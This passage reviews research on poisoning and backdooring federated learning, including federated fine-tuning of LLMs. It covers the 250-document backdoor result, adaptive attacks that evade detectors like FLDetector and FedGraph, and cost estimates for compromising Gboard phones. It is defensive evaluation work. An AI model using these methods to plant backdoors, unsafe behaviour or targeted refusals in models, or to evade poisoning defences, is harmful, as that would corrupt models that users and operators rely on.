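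A repaired model that scores above the unattacked one has received extra safety training, so its score doesn't show that the effects of the harmful training are gone. A fairer comparison would give the unattacked model the same extra training. Li, Ngai and colleagues (2024), in *PEFT-as-an-Attack! Jailbreaking Language Models during Federated Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, also found that safety training after an attack cut the attack's success rate from as much as 80% to below 10%, but significantly reduced accuracy on the task the clients wanted the model to learn.

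Backdoors are harder to repair because the server's operator doesn't know the trigger. Outside federated training, *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) found that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning left backdoors nearly intact, though a modified version weakened them considerably.

Safety scores can also miss tampering that makes a model refuse too much. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), malicious clients taught a federated model to refuse questions on one chosen topic, and refusals became more common as the share of malicious clients rose. A test that counts refusals of harmful requests as safe would not detect this.

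### Backdoors in generated text

*FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five backdoors on LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Ten clients took part in every round, and up to four were malicious. The malicious clients also multiplied their updates by 1.2, so the attack went slightly beyond poisoning data.

FLAME did not stop these attacks, and neither did FreqFed, which looks for malicious updates by analysing their frequency components. In one task, FLAME caught 7.5% to 31% of the malicious updates while discarding 40% to 61% of the honest ones. With the geometric median, backdoors succeeded 47% to 91% of the time. Heavy privacy noise blocked every backdoor, but the model then produced nonsense.

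Chen and colleagues' defence, FedGraph, shares FoolsGold's assumption that malicious clients resemble one another more than honest clients do. The server links two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates exceeds 0.8. It then describes each client by its number of links, its closeness to the others and how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. A clustering method keeps the majority and discards outliers. FedGraph found 95.5% of malicious updates on average and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones.

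The abstract reports attack success rates consistently below 10% under FedGraph, but the detailed results include rates of 21% for one backdoor that unlocks harmful answers and up to 50% for one that changes sentiment labels. Much of the 50% is ordinary error, since the rate was about the same without the trigger.

FedGraph had a perplexity of 353, while plain averaging had more than 255,000. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, and a value of 353 corresponds to choosing among 353 equally likely words at each step. Values this high suggest that something went wrong with the training or the measurement, so they are weak evidence that FedGraph preserves usefulness.

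Strong heterogeneity also weakened detection. At a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, FedGraph found only 56% of the malicious updates in one attack and wrongly flagged 15% of the honest ones. An attacker who knew the detection rule could try to vary the malicious clients' data more. In Ye and colleagues' test, malicious clients held two different unsafe datasets and no clusters appeared, which suggests that this might work.

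### Poison spread across honest clients

Every client can hold some poisoned text without being malicious, because organisations often train on public datasets or conversations with users. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, tested this case with Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, using ten clients with similar data and a LoRA rank of 4. When 2% of the data at every client carried a backdoor, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time. When only one client held poisoned data, and it made up 10% of that client's data, the attack succeeded less than 1% of the time. With four clients each holding that share of poisoned data, it succeeded more than 60% of the time.

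Krum and FreqFed kept the backdoor's success near zero while fewer than half of the clients held poisoned data, but failed once most did. By contrast, FreqFed failed in Chen and colleagues' tests, where clients' data differed more and malicious clients enlarged their updates. Krum did far better against the backdoor than against attacks that train the model to give unsafe answers. Both defences work better when honest clients have similar data, and updates that add a narrow backdoor may be easier to distinguish than those that make the model generally willing to answer unsafe requests.

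When most clients hold some poison, it makes more sense to look for bad examples than for bad clients. In *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each client analyses the gradient of every example, groups the examples, and sends a summary of the main group to the server. The server compares summaries across clients, which helps clients whose own data is mostly poisoned. According to the paper, the method finds 92% to 100% of poisoned examples and reduces attack success almost to zero.

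The exchange of summaries addresses the difficulty of detecting poisoned examples from one client's data alone. When each of ten clients ran a similar detector, designed for centralised data, on a tenth of the data with Llama, it missed about half of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still worked at least 86% of the time. ProtegoFed relies on clients to run the filter and delete what it finds, so it protects honest organisations from bad data but not from a malicious member.

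| Study | Models | Tampered data among ten clients | Defence | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | LLaMA2-7B-Chat, negative-sentiment backdoors | Up to four clients, updates enlarged | Plain averaging | 44% to 92% |
| Chen and colleagues | Same | Same | FLAME | 49% to 88% |
| Chen and colleagues | Same | Same | FedGraph | 0% |
| Zhao, Hu and Liu | Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B | 2% of data at every client | Plain averaging | Over 70% |
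| Zhao, Hu and Liu | Same | 10% of data at four clients | Plain averaging | Over 60% |
| Zhao, Hu and Liu | Same | 10% of data at fewer than half of clients | Krum or FreqFed | Near 0% |
| *ProtegoFed* | Llama | 10% of data at every client | Centralised detector, run by each client | 86% to 92% |

Defences designed for image classifiers carry over only partly to language models. They can stop a backdoor when few clients hold it and the honest clients are similar, but they have done little against data that makes a model less safe in general.

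### Learning from preferences

Many developers also train models on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. *Why Distributed LLM Post-Training and Decentralized Alignment Are Now Essential* (2026) says federated versions of this training are largely absent from the literature. It calls Krum and the median only partial defences because honest clients' gradients may differ. With preference data, a rule that removes outliers could remove a minority's values along with an attack.

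*FedDetox* (2026) proposes cleaning data on the client's device to guard against accidental poisoning in federated fine-tuning, such as from angry emails. Some reinforcement learning scores answers with fixed rules instead of using preference labels. However, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that other researchers have poisoned this kind of training when untrusted machines generated the answers.

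### The 250-document result

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attacker needs to poison a certain share of the training data or a certain number of documents. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and other institutions, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The poisoned documents were designed to plant a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

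With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those documents were 0.00016% of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed. The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, even as they increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

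All these experiments used centralised training, but averaging client updates doesn't by itself rule out the same result in federated training. If $K$ clients each take one training step on $b$ examples, the average of their gradients equals the gradient of one batch of $Kb$ examples. Each poisoned example then has a weight of $1/(Kb)$, as it would in centralised training with a batch of that size.

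Souly and colleagues kept the fine-tuning batch at 32 examples, so adding clean data meant more steps, and each poisoned example still had a weight of 1/32 in the step that used it. Adding clean data to a federation through extra rounds is similar, but adding honest clients to each round gives every poisoned example less weight, so a fixed number of them may no longer be enough for the attack to succeed.

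Longer local training could weaken the attack further. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data to learn a backdoor. A client may take many such steps alone, but the shared model receives them as one update, diluted by the other clients' updates. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, continued training on clean data also weakened the backdoors.

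Repetition helps the attacker. In Ye and colleagues' set-up, a client takes part in about 30 rounds and uses 160 examples each time, so it goes through its 500 examples nearly ten times. An attacker whose phone takes part once among 5,000 has no such advantage. Zhao, Hu and Liu show that the spread of poison across clients matters, but they didn't hold the number of poisoned examples fixed while adding clean data, so their results can't settle the question.

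### Whether a low rank protects the model

A lower LoRA rank leaves fewer directions in which training can change the model, which might make a backdoor harder to plant. Outside federated training, *Does Low Rank Adaptation Lead to Lower Robustness against Training-Time Attacks?* (2025) found that LoRA resisted backdoors better than full fine-tuning, by up to 30% on some tasks, but lost more accuracy under untargeted poisoning.

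Two federated studies offer only indirect comparisons. In *When the Aggregator Cheats* (2026), a backdoor was harder to plant in LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B at rank 512 than at rank 1,024 or with full fine-tuning. The attacker was the server, and the lower rank also made ordinary training harder. *Heterogeneity-Oblivious Robust Federated Learning* (2025) studied forged updates, apparently in other kinds of model, and found that accuracy under attack was highest at rank 16 and about two percentage points lower at rank 64.

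The experiments with poisoned clients give little reason to rely on a low rank as a defence. Zhao, Hu and Liu planted backdoors that worked more than 90% of the time at rank 4, and in Tao and colleagues' experiments, models lost most of their safety at rank 8.

### What a decisive experiment would look like

A decisive experiment would separate the effects of averaging, the amount of poison and how the poison is distributed. It would use a current model that already refuses harmful requests, because the main experiments so far used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, some without prior safety training. One arm would have ten organisations, all taking part in every round. Another would have several hundred clients and sample enough of them each round that attackers almost never form a majority. Honest clients would have text from different fields, and malicious clients would alter only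 their data.

The researchers would fix the number of poisoned examples, for instance at 50, 250 and 1,000, and place them either at one client or across many. They would then add clean data in two separate ways, by running more rounds and by including more clients per round. A centralised run on the same pooled data, with the same number of passes, would show how much protection comes from averaging. Repeating the experiments at ranks 4, 32 and 256 would test whether rank matters.

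The experiments would test each defence against attacks that make the model give unsafe answers, plant a backdoor in it, or make it refuse requests on a single topic. Detectors that need labelled attacks would be trained on one of these attacks and tested on the others. Some attackers would know the defence and vary their data to evade it. Safety training after the last round would also be applied to a model that nobody had attacked. The experiments would use several random seeds and measure harmful answers with and without the trigger, wrongful refusals by topic, and usefulness to each honest client.

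Averaging would offer little protection if 250 poisoned examples still worked as the number of clients per round grew. If the number of examples needed rose with the number of clients, large federations would have an advantage over centralised training. A defence would pass only if it stopped an unfamiliar attack without making the model less useful to the client whose text least resembled the other clients' text.

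## Audits of how the defences were tested

Researchers have seldom given published defences a demanding test. *Decoding FL Defenses*, by Momin Khan, Virat Shejwalkar and colleagues at the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, examined how 50 papers on defences set up their experiments, then retested three of the defences under harder conditions.

The February 2025 version is a preprint marked "Manuscript submitted to ACM". An earlier version has the header of NDSS, a security conference held in February 2024, but its DOI is an unfinished placeholder. Neither version shows that a journal or conference accepted the paper. Both versions have the same survey figures, so the survey describes practice up to about 2023.

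### What 50 papers tested

| Choice in the experiments | Share of the 50 papers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST as the dataset | About 30% | Digits are easy to learn, so a model may survive an attack without help |
| Evenly divided data | About 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so a bad one stands out |
| FedSGD instead of FedAvg | About 40% | Slow training gives the attacker more rounds |
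| Simple attacks, such as random updates or flipped labels | About 40% | A stronger attack might succeed |
| Cross-device setting | 24% | The other papers don't show whether a defence works with phones that rarely return |
| Results for each client | 4% | An average can hide clients for whom the model fails |

Using FedSGD probably makes a defence look worse, whereas easy data and weak attacks make it look better. The MNIST figure also needs some caution. According to the abstract, about 30% of the papers used only MNIST, and according to the introduction, most papers used it. The detailed discussion gives 30% without specifying whether those papers also used other datasets.

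Khan and colleagues call label flipping a simple attack because forged updates can do more harm. Tests of a defence against poisoned data should still include label flipping, but the result means little if the flipped labels would have done no damage without the defence.

*BRFID* (2026) tests a network intrusion detection system with three clients, one of which flips labels. The system is 99.96% accurate without an attack. Even with no defence in place, the attack changes this by at most 0.02 percentage points, so any defence added to this experiment would appear to work. The attack has little effect because each client contributes 100 decision trees to a majority vote, and the 200 trees from honest clients outvote the 100 poisoned ones.

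Other recent tests are narrow in different ways. *STAR-FL* (2026) simulates 20 clients and a backdoor with a fixed, plus-shaped trigger. On Fashion-MNIST with 20% malicious clients, the backdoor succeeded only 2.9% of the time. This result may not hold for optimised triggers. In BackFed, Krum also did well against a fixed trigger but failed completely against IBA's optimised one.

*FoggyTrust* (2026), a version of FLTrust with several intermediate servers, tests only one data-poisoning attack, label flipping. Two of the forging attacks in its tests were optimised against the trimmed mean and Krum, so they are not adaptive attacks on FoggyTrust. The paper includes a harder dataset than most, photographs from wildlife cameras, but limited computing power kept training on it to 200 iterations. Such tests are still in use, but three papers are too few to show how common they are.

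### Three defences under harder conditions

Khan and colleagues retested the trimmed mean, FLDetector and FedRecover, usually with 20% malicious clients. The attackers forged their updates to lower the model's overall accuracy, and in most tests they could also see the honest clients' updates. One attack, Stat-Opt, reverses the direction of the honest clients' average update and enlarges the result. The other, Dyn-Opt, which Khan's co-authors Shejwalkar and Houmansadr had devised in earlier work, searches in each round for the largest distortion that the aggregation rule will accept.

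Under Stat-Opt, the trimmed mean lost less than 1% of its accuracy on MNIST with FedAvg, while the largest loss on CIFAR-10 was 50%. In a different set-up elsewhere in the paper, the same attack lowered accuracy from 98% to 96% on MNIST and from 70.8% to 42.7% on CIFAR-10. The results also depend on the training algorithm. The original FedRecover study trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, and Stat-Opt lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. FedAvg reached 98% in 50 rounds, which left the attacker much less time.

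MNIST is an easier test only for some attacks and algorithms, such as label flipping in Jebreel and colleagues' experiments. In FLPoison, seven of the eight forging attacks did more damage on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues' conclusion that MNIST is "intrinsically robust" is therefore too general. Their comparison across datasets also has no results for plain averaging, so it can't show how much of the protection comes from the dataset and how much from the aggregation rule.

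How researchers divide a dataset among clients can also change the result, even when it makes little difference without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, Khan and colleagues compared the Dirichlet method with one from Fang and colleagues, which sorts clients into groups and gives each group extra examples of one class. Clients within a group then have nearly the same mix of data. At the most skewed settings and without an attack, the trimmed mean reached 84% accuracy with Fang's method and 86% with the Dirichlet method. Under the Stat-Opt attack, it reached 75% with Fang's method and 59% with the Dirichlet method. The Dyn-Opt attack reduced accuracy with the Dirichlet method to 51%.

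FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates don't match predictions from earlier rounds, classified every client correctly on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST but missed every malicious client on FEMNIST. The researchers had added slight noise to the images or labels in all three datasets to make the tasks harder, so the result doesn't show that FLDetector would fail on unaltered FEMNIST. They attribute the failure to greater variety among FEMNIST's writers, which makes honest updates differ more from one another and malicious ones harder to distinguish.

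FedRecover, which reconstructs a model after someone has identified the attackers, also did better on easy data. On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. The recovered models remained 11 points short of the original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points short on CIFAR-10. Even without an attack, FedRecover's estimates of the honest updates were too inaccurate to restore the original models on these two datasets.

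A bigger doubt about FedRecover's value is that ordinary retraining can produce a more accurate model for the same amount of client computation. On FEMNIST, FedRecover reached about 76% accuracy when clients computed fresh updates in 40 rounds, a fifth of the total. Restarting with only the honest clients and training for 40 rounds reached about 80%. FedRecover also requires the operator to store every client's updates.

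Only one retest was on the scale of a phone network. It used text from 342,477 Stack Overflow users, with 50 taking part in each round. The attack did significant damage when 20% of clients were malicious, but plain averaging was unaffected when fewer than 5% were. A defence might appear to work at that scale only because too few clients were malicious to do damage.

### Accuracy for each client and class

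Even in a well-designed test, overall accuracy can understate the harm to individual clients. In the FEMNIST experiment with the trimmed mean, the attack lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, but most clients ended up below 66%.

Khan and colleagues also removed 90% of the examples from nine of CIFAR-10's ten classes. The trimmed mean then seemed more robust because the common class kept overall accuracy up, at 48% under attack compared with 43% for the balanced dataset. But the attack cut average per-class accuracy from 52% to 27%.

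Stat-Opt is designed to degrade the model as a whole. Overall accuracy is likely to hide even more of the harm from flipped labels, because that harm is concentrated in a few classes.

### What forged updates reveal about poisoned data

The retests show that the original evidence for these defences was weaker than it seemed. But every attacker in the retests could write an update directly, so the results don't establish that the defences fail against attackers who can only poison data.

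Shejwalkar and colleagues found that all their data-poisoning attacks on cross-silo training had negligible effects, whether the tampered data was concentrated in a few organisations or spread across all of them. Someone could therefore test the median or Krum in the same setting and report almost no loss of accuracy, even though plain averaging would have done as well. The attacks aimed to lower overall accuracy, so the finding doesn't cover backdoors.

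The criticisms of tests that use easy datasets, evenly divided data and overall accuracy still apply when the data is poisoned. But the size of the losses doesn't transfer, so the 50% loss on CIFAR-10 is not the expected effect of flipped labels.

### Attackers who know the defence

Khan and colleagues designed an adaptive attack on FLDetector in which malicious clients keep their updates close to those the server predicts for them. They tested the attack on four datasets, using both FedSGD and FedAvg, with 5% to 20% malicious clients. FLDetector missed at least some malicious clients in 30 of the 32 combinations. The table gives their results with 20% malicious clients.

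| Dataset | Attackers missed, FedSGD | Honest clients flagged, FedSGD | Attackers missed, FedAvg | Honest clients flagged, FedAvg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 45% | 100% | 1% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30% | 62% | 100% | 6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 33% | 35% | 67% | 17% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

On MNIST with FedSGD, the defence would have raised the attackers' share of clients from 20% to 31%, because it would have removed 36 honest clients out of 100 and none of the 20 attackers. On the same dataset, the defence had detected attackers perfectly when they used the ordinary attack.

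These figures measure only detection. An update that stays close to the prediction may do little harm, but the results don't include the accuracy of models trained under the adaptive attack. The researchers instead examined how detection errors would affect FedRecover on FEMNIST. If FLDetector missed 30% of attackers and wrongly removed 30% of honest clients, FedRecover reached 67% accuracy, barely above the 66% measured after the attack.

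The people who designed older attacks didn't know about a newer defence, whereas a real attacker can read the published paper and look for a weakness. If a defence is tested only against older attacks, they may fail because the defence is sound or because their designers were targeting a different one, and the experiment can't show which. In *Advancing Hybrid Defense for Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024), a new attack called Trapsetter did more damage than earlier ones, and the paper warns against assuming that existing defences are secure.

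The adaptive attack on FLDetector requires control of the update, so it isn't direct evidence about an attacker who can only change data. That attacker can still adapt by choosing which examples to tamper with, how many, and whether all the malicious clients should hold similar data. A fair test of FoolsGold or FedGraph, for example, would include malicious clients whose data differs from one client to the next. A failed adaptive attack is only modest evidence for a defence, because the researchers may not have tried hard enough to break it, especially if they also designed it.

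Tests of a defence should include simple attacks as well as stronger ones. *Cross-Attack Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) compared several aggregation rules on CIFAR-10 with three malicious clients among ten. Under random noise, plain averaging and the trimmed mean fell to 9.4% and 9.6% accuracy, about the level of guessing. Both were competitive under ALIE, a subtler attack that reduced Multi-Krum to 38.7%. Every existing rule in the comparison failed against at least one of three attacks.

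*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) found the same pattern. Krum worked against one attack on CIFAR-10 but collapsed under two others on Fashion-MNIST, and plain averaging was not always the weakest rule. Both papers study forged updates and present a new defence that does well across the attacks, so their rankings need independent confirmation. Their results for the older rules are still a good reason not to trust a test with a single attack.

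### Errors in the attacks

Mistakes in code can make attacks look stronger than they are, and defences weaker. Dao and colleagues found several mistakes when they assembled BackFed from published code.

The most common mistake was adding the trigger after the photograph had been normalised. Software usually normalises a photograph before a network receives it, converting the pixel values to a standard scale. An attacker can alter the photograph but normally can't change the normalised values. Most of the attacks did change them, and the inserted values may not match any colour that a real photograph could contain.

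In the published code for A3FL, poisoned images could take values from −2 to 2. Dao and colleagues call this impossible because normalised values must lie between 0 and 1, and they report that the attack became significantly less effective when they corrected it. They are right if normalising means scaling pixels to that range. But many programs instead subtract the average pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, which gives valid CIFAR-10 values from roughly −2 to 2, so the size of the error depends on which conversion the code used. Either way, the error doesn't account for the attack's success, because A3FL still succeeded almost every time against plain averaging in BackFed.

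Neurotoxin's experiments used the same data to train the backdoor and to test it. A model can memorise examples it has seen, so this doesn't show how well the backdoor works on new inputs. A fourth error was in the code for an attack called 3DFed. Its copy of the DeepSight defence miscalculated the distances between clusters, which significantly impaired its ability to detect malicious updates. The reported finding that 3DFed evades DeepSight therefore rests partly on tests of a faulty version.

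Dao and colleagues don't give results before and after each correction, so we don't know how much these errors changed the published success rates. They do show that the bias can favour either the defence or the attack. Researchers who propose a defence have a reason to test it against weak attacks, and those who propose an attack have little reason to look for bugs in the defences it beats.

### Tuning

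Most defences have settings that someone must choose, such as a clipping limit, a threshold or an assumed number of attackers. A comparison is unfair if researchers tune their own method but run the others with default values. Even in FLPoison, unsuitable settings probably weakened one attack and stopped some defences from running.

Using the settings from the original paper doesn't always reproduce its results. Khan and colleagues couldn't match FedRecover's reported accuracy on Fashion-MNIST with the learning rate its designers gave, so they used one ten times as high. They also tuned their experiments on validation data pooled from all the clients, which a real server doesn't have. A defence that needs such data to find a good clipping limit will do worse in deployment than in the experiment.

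Knowing the attack is an even bigger advantage. Researchers who choose a threshold after seeing which value stops the backdoor are measuring how well the defence could work with the ideal threshold. An operator has to choose the threshold before the attack and may never learn whether it was right.

### Repeated runs

Training results depend partly on the random seed, the number that starts the computer's random number generator. The seed determines the initial model, the order of the examples and often which clients are malicious. If accuracy varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the gap between two equally good defences, each run once, will have a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. A lead of 4 points could therefore be luck. Averaging five runs of each defence would reduce the gap's standard deviation to about 0.9 points.

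A large benchmark can use its computing time on many settings instead of many seeds. If it runs 500 combinations of dataset, model and attack once each, the uncertainty in the gap between two defences is still 2.1 points in any one setting. But if the random errors are independent, the average gap over all 500 has a standard deviation of only about 0.1 points. Such a benchmark can therefore support a claim about which defence did better on average across those settings, but not about any one setting. It also gives no direct measure of how much results vary between seeds.

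The average may also be less certain than it looks. If all 500 runs use the same seed, they may share the same division of clients or choice of attackers, so their errors won't be independent. If the settings come from only five datasets, the runs provide much weaker evidence about a sixth than 500 separate results would.

Choosing the best result makes the problem worse. If ten equally good defences are each run once, with the same standard deviation of 1.5 points, the apparent winner will on average score 2.3 points above its true accuracy. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) is unusually open about this. It screened methods with one seed, then ran the winners with at least three, including the original one, and it describes the final averages as optimistic for that reason.

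Repeating an experiment takes little time when the model is small. That study ran four aggregation rules under five attacks and without an attack in about 41 minutes per seed on one ordinary computer. Larger networks take longer, but BackFed ran more than seven times as fast as FLPoison when 100 clients trained in each round.

### Failures that nobody reports

A survey of published papers can't include experiments that researchers left out. If researchers tried a defence on six datasets and reported only the four where it worked, Khan and colleagues' percentages would not show the two failures.

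Evidence from federated learning without attackers suggests that selective testing matters. In *State of the Union*, Su, Li and Li compared many methods claimed to train better models than FedAvg or train them faster. Under the same conditions, many didn't consistently beat FedAvg with randomly chosen clients, and some did worse. Su and colleagues note that researchers had tested each method in their own simulator, which may have favoured it. They didn't study defences, but most papers on defences also test a new method in its designers' own set-up.

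A comparison is more believable when it includes the settings where the defence was beaten. *Compression Footprints* reports that its defence had the best accuracy in only 7 of 18 settings and was within 1.7 points of the best in the others. This is more useful to an operator than an average because it shows how much accuracy they might lose by choosing this defence for the wrong task.

### A standard for a convincing test

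A test of a defence against poisoned data is convincing if the researchers do the following:

1. They show that the attack does real damage under plain averaging, and they report every rule's accuracy without an attack.
2. They use several tasks, at least one of them harder than MNIST and one with data from real, separate clients, and they vary how much the clients differ.
3. They keep attacks that only change data separate from those that alter training or updates, and state both the share of malicious clients and the share of their examples that is poisoned.
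4. They combine simple attacks with stronger ones and include an adaptive attack, preferably by someone who didn't design the defence.
5. They put equal effort into tuning every method, and use only information that a real server would have before the attack.
6. They run every method with the same five or more seeds, report the spread, and use new seeds once they have picked a winner.
7. They report results for each class and client as well as the average, and include the settings where the defence failed.
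8. They publish their code, add triggers to the original inputs, and test on examples that played no part in training.

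## What is known from deployed systems

A realistic test of a defence depends on figures that only operators have, such as how many clients join a round and how often the same client returns. Google has published many of these for its Gboard keyboard.

### What operators have published

Xu, Zhang and colleagues report in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023) that Google trains separate keyboard models for each combination of language and country. The smallest population, Portuguese speakers in Portugal, had about 830,000 phones, and the largest, in Brazil, had 16.6 million. At least 6,500 phones took part in each round, and training ran for 430 to 3,600 rounds. After taking part, a phone had to wait two to six days before it could join again, so no phone contributed to a model more than eight times.

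In Gboard, each phone clips its own update, and the server adds random noise for differential privacy. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) reports that Google by then required differential privacy for all new Gboard language models. Google also used secure aggregation to train two models, one for US English and one for Spanish in Spain, but this was notably slower. Google adopted these measures to protect users' privacy, but clipping and limited participation also restrict what a tampered phone can do.

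*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) counts more than thirty Gboard models trained with differential privacy and mentions production systems at Apple and Meta. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's system led to models for personalised speech recognition in Siri and for the QuickType keyboard. It also cites systems that train on medical records from several hospitals and financial data from several banks.

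Fubon Financial Holdings in Taiwan used federated learning for a fraud detector. RAND's *Bilateral AI Partnerships Alone Won't Secure Australia. Here’s a Multilateral Alternative* (2026) credits the detector with an 80% success rate and with keeping NT$360 million from criminals. RAND doesn't say how many institutions supplied data or how Fubon would notice bad data from one of them.

The available federated learning software offers little protection against poisoning. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* lists 14 platforms, and 11 of them have no defence against it. The other three, from IBM, Alibaba and the Flower project, offer Krum, and two of them also offer Bulyan. However, several of the 14 are only simulators, and a list of features doesn't show which defences operators have switched on or added.

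### No public record of an attack

No poisoning of a deployed federated system appears to be publicly documented. That is weak evidence of safety, because the checks operators are known to run could easily miss an attack.

Google tests each new Gboard model on live users against the model it would replace. This would catch a model that had stopped working, but small losses are normal. In one test, users picked the suggestions of a US English model trained with privacy noise 0.39% less often than those of a model trained without it, and Xu and colleagues describe the two as comparable. An attack that did the same amount of damage would look like an effect of the noise. A backdoor on a rare phrase would probably not change how often users pick suggestions at all.

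Large failures can also happen without an attack. A German-language model made no progress in its first 1,000 rounds when Google used a clipping limit that adjusted automatically. In a hospital network, staff who found a mislabelled archive would probably treat it as a mistake, and may be unable to tell whether it was deliberate.

### How many clients an attacker could control

Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, offer an estimate in place of this missing evidence. They argue that an attacker could tamper with the data of at most about 0.1% of phones in a large network and forge the updates of at most about 0.01%. Earlier studies of attacks that lower accuracy had assumed 20% to 50%. The lower figures come from surveys and expert discussions, including at a Google workshop in 2020, rather than from measurements.

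Their argument is mainly about cost. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% of them would be 250 million phones. An attacker would have to buy phones at about $25 each, rent a network of hacked phones or build such a network through a popular app, then keep it hidden from anti-malware services. Forging updates also takes engineers who can keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could make more money from stolen passwords, advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's maker might reach a much larger share of phones, but would probably also control the server, and then no defence on the server would help.

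The cost is different for a single language. In Portugal, 0.1% of 830,000 phones is 830 phones, which would cost about $21,000 at $25 each. In Brazil, 0.1% would be 16,600 phones, costing $415,000. These sums leave out labour and the risk of detection, but a company or a government could afford them. Persuading 830 real users to type the same phrase might cost even less and would require no fake or hacked phones.

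Researchers continue to test shares of malicious clients much larger than 0.1%. *XFED* (2026) simulates a network of 10,000 clients in which 2,000 (20%) are malicious, whereas a 0.1% share would be 10 clients.

### What tampered data did at 0.1%

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning with flipped labels. Attackers pooled all the compromised clients' data, made extra examples by adding noise to existing ones, and flipped the labels either by a fixed rule or to the class with the lowest probability under their own model. Where appropriate, the researchers reported whichever version did more damage. The table shows the results with plain averaging and 0.1% of clients compromised. Purchase is a dataset of shopping records in 100 classes.

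| Dataset | Clients | Clients per round | Compromised clients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 34 | 83.4% → 81.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1 | 86.6% → 85.1% |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 5 | 85.4% → 85.3% |

These figures, from the paper's introduction, give a loss of two percentage points on FEMNIST, but its results section gives a loss of about five.

The attackers had far more data than a real phone would hold. The compromised CIFAR-10 client trained on 50,000 tampered images, as many as all the honest clients had together. In another experiment on FEMNIST and CIFAR-10, the damage was negligible when up to 1% of clients were compromised, even if each of those held 1,000 times as much data as an average honest client. The researchers therefore recommend limiting how much data each client may use. A phone's own software could enforce this limit against an attacker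 who tampers only with data.

Clipping, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean limited the drop in accuracy to about one percentage point or less at the shares of compromised clients considered realistic, whether attackers forged updates or tampered with data. Even with 1% of clients compromised, the drop stayed below one point in most settings. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients forging updates, accuracy was unaffected under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean and fell by less than five points under clipping.

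Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that clipping is enough in production and question the need for more elaborate rules. Their comparison without an attacker supports this conclusion. On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, clipping matched the 86.6% accuracy of plain averaging, while Krum reached 46.9% and CRFL 64.1%. An operator who adopted Krum or CRFL to guard against a loss of 1.5 points would lose far more accuracy than that.

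The evidence is good on attacks that try to lower overall accuracy in a large network. But data from real deployments is private, so none of the three datasets contains text, which Gboard learns from.

### What sampling does to the numbers

Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness of plain averaging to sampling, since many rounds include no compromised client. If a share $q$ of all clients is compromised and the server picks $n$ of them at random from a large population, the chance that it picks no compromised client is

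$$P(\text{none}) = (1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.1\%$, this gives very different results for different systems.

| Setting | Clients per round | Compromised clients expected | Rounds with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 and Purchase tests | 25 | 0.025 | 97.5% |
| FEMNIST test | 50 | 0.05 | 95% |
| A network that samples 1,000 phones | 1,000 | 1 | 37% |
| Gboard | 6,500 | 6.5 | 0.15% |

Almost every Gboard round would therefore include an attacker, which is a large advantage for someone who forges updates. Under plain averaging, a single update of unlimited size can ruin the model in the round it arrives, and Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this attack did more harm when the server picked more clients. Clipping prevents this attack by limiting the size of each update.

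The size of the round matters much less for tampered data. A compromised phone among 50 has 2% of the weight in one round and none in most others. In Gboard, an average of 6.5 compromised phones among 6,500 would have 0.1% of the weight in nearly every round. The average share is the same in both cases, and the number of clients per round made no noticeable difference to data poisoning in the experiments.

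A consortium of ten equal hospitals does not have this protection, because one bad member has 10% of the weight in every round, 100 times the 0.1% assumed for phones.

### Backdoors at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues studied attacks on overall accuracy and excluded backdoors. They acknowledge in an appendix that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even in systems with state-of-the-art defences. Their conclusion that clipping suffices therefore doesn't extend to backdoors.

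In the earlier word-prediction experiment from *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attack needed 8 clients sending forged updates to reach 50% success. They made up 0.01% of all clients, the share Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for this kind of attack. With tampered data alone, the attack needed 400 clients, or 0.5%, which is five times the 0.1% they consider realistic for data tampering. In Portugal, 0.5% of Gboard's phones would be 4,150 phones, which would cost about $104,000 at $25 each.

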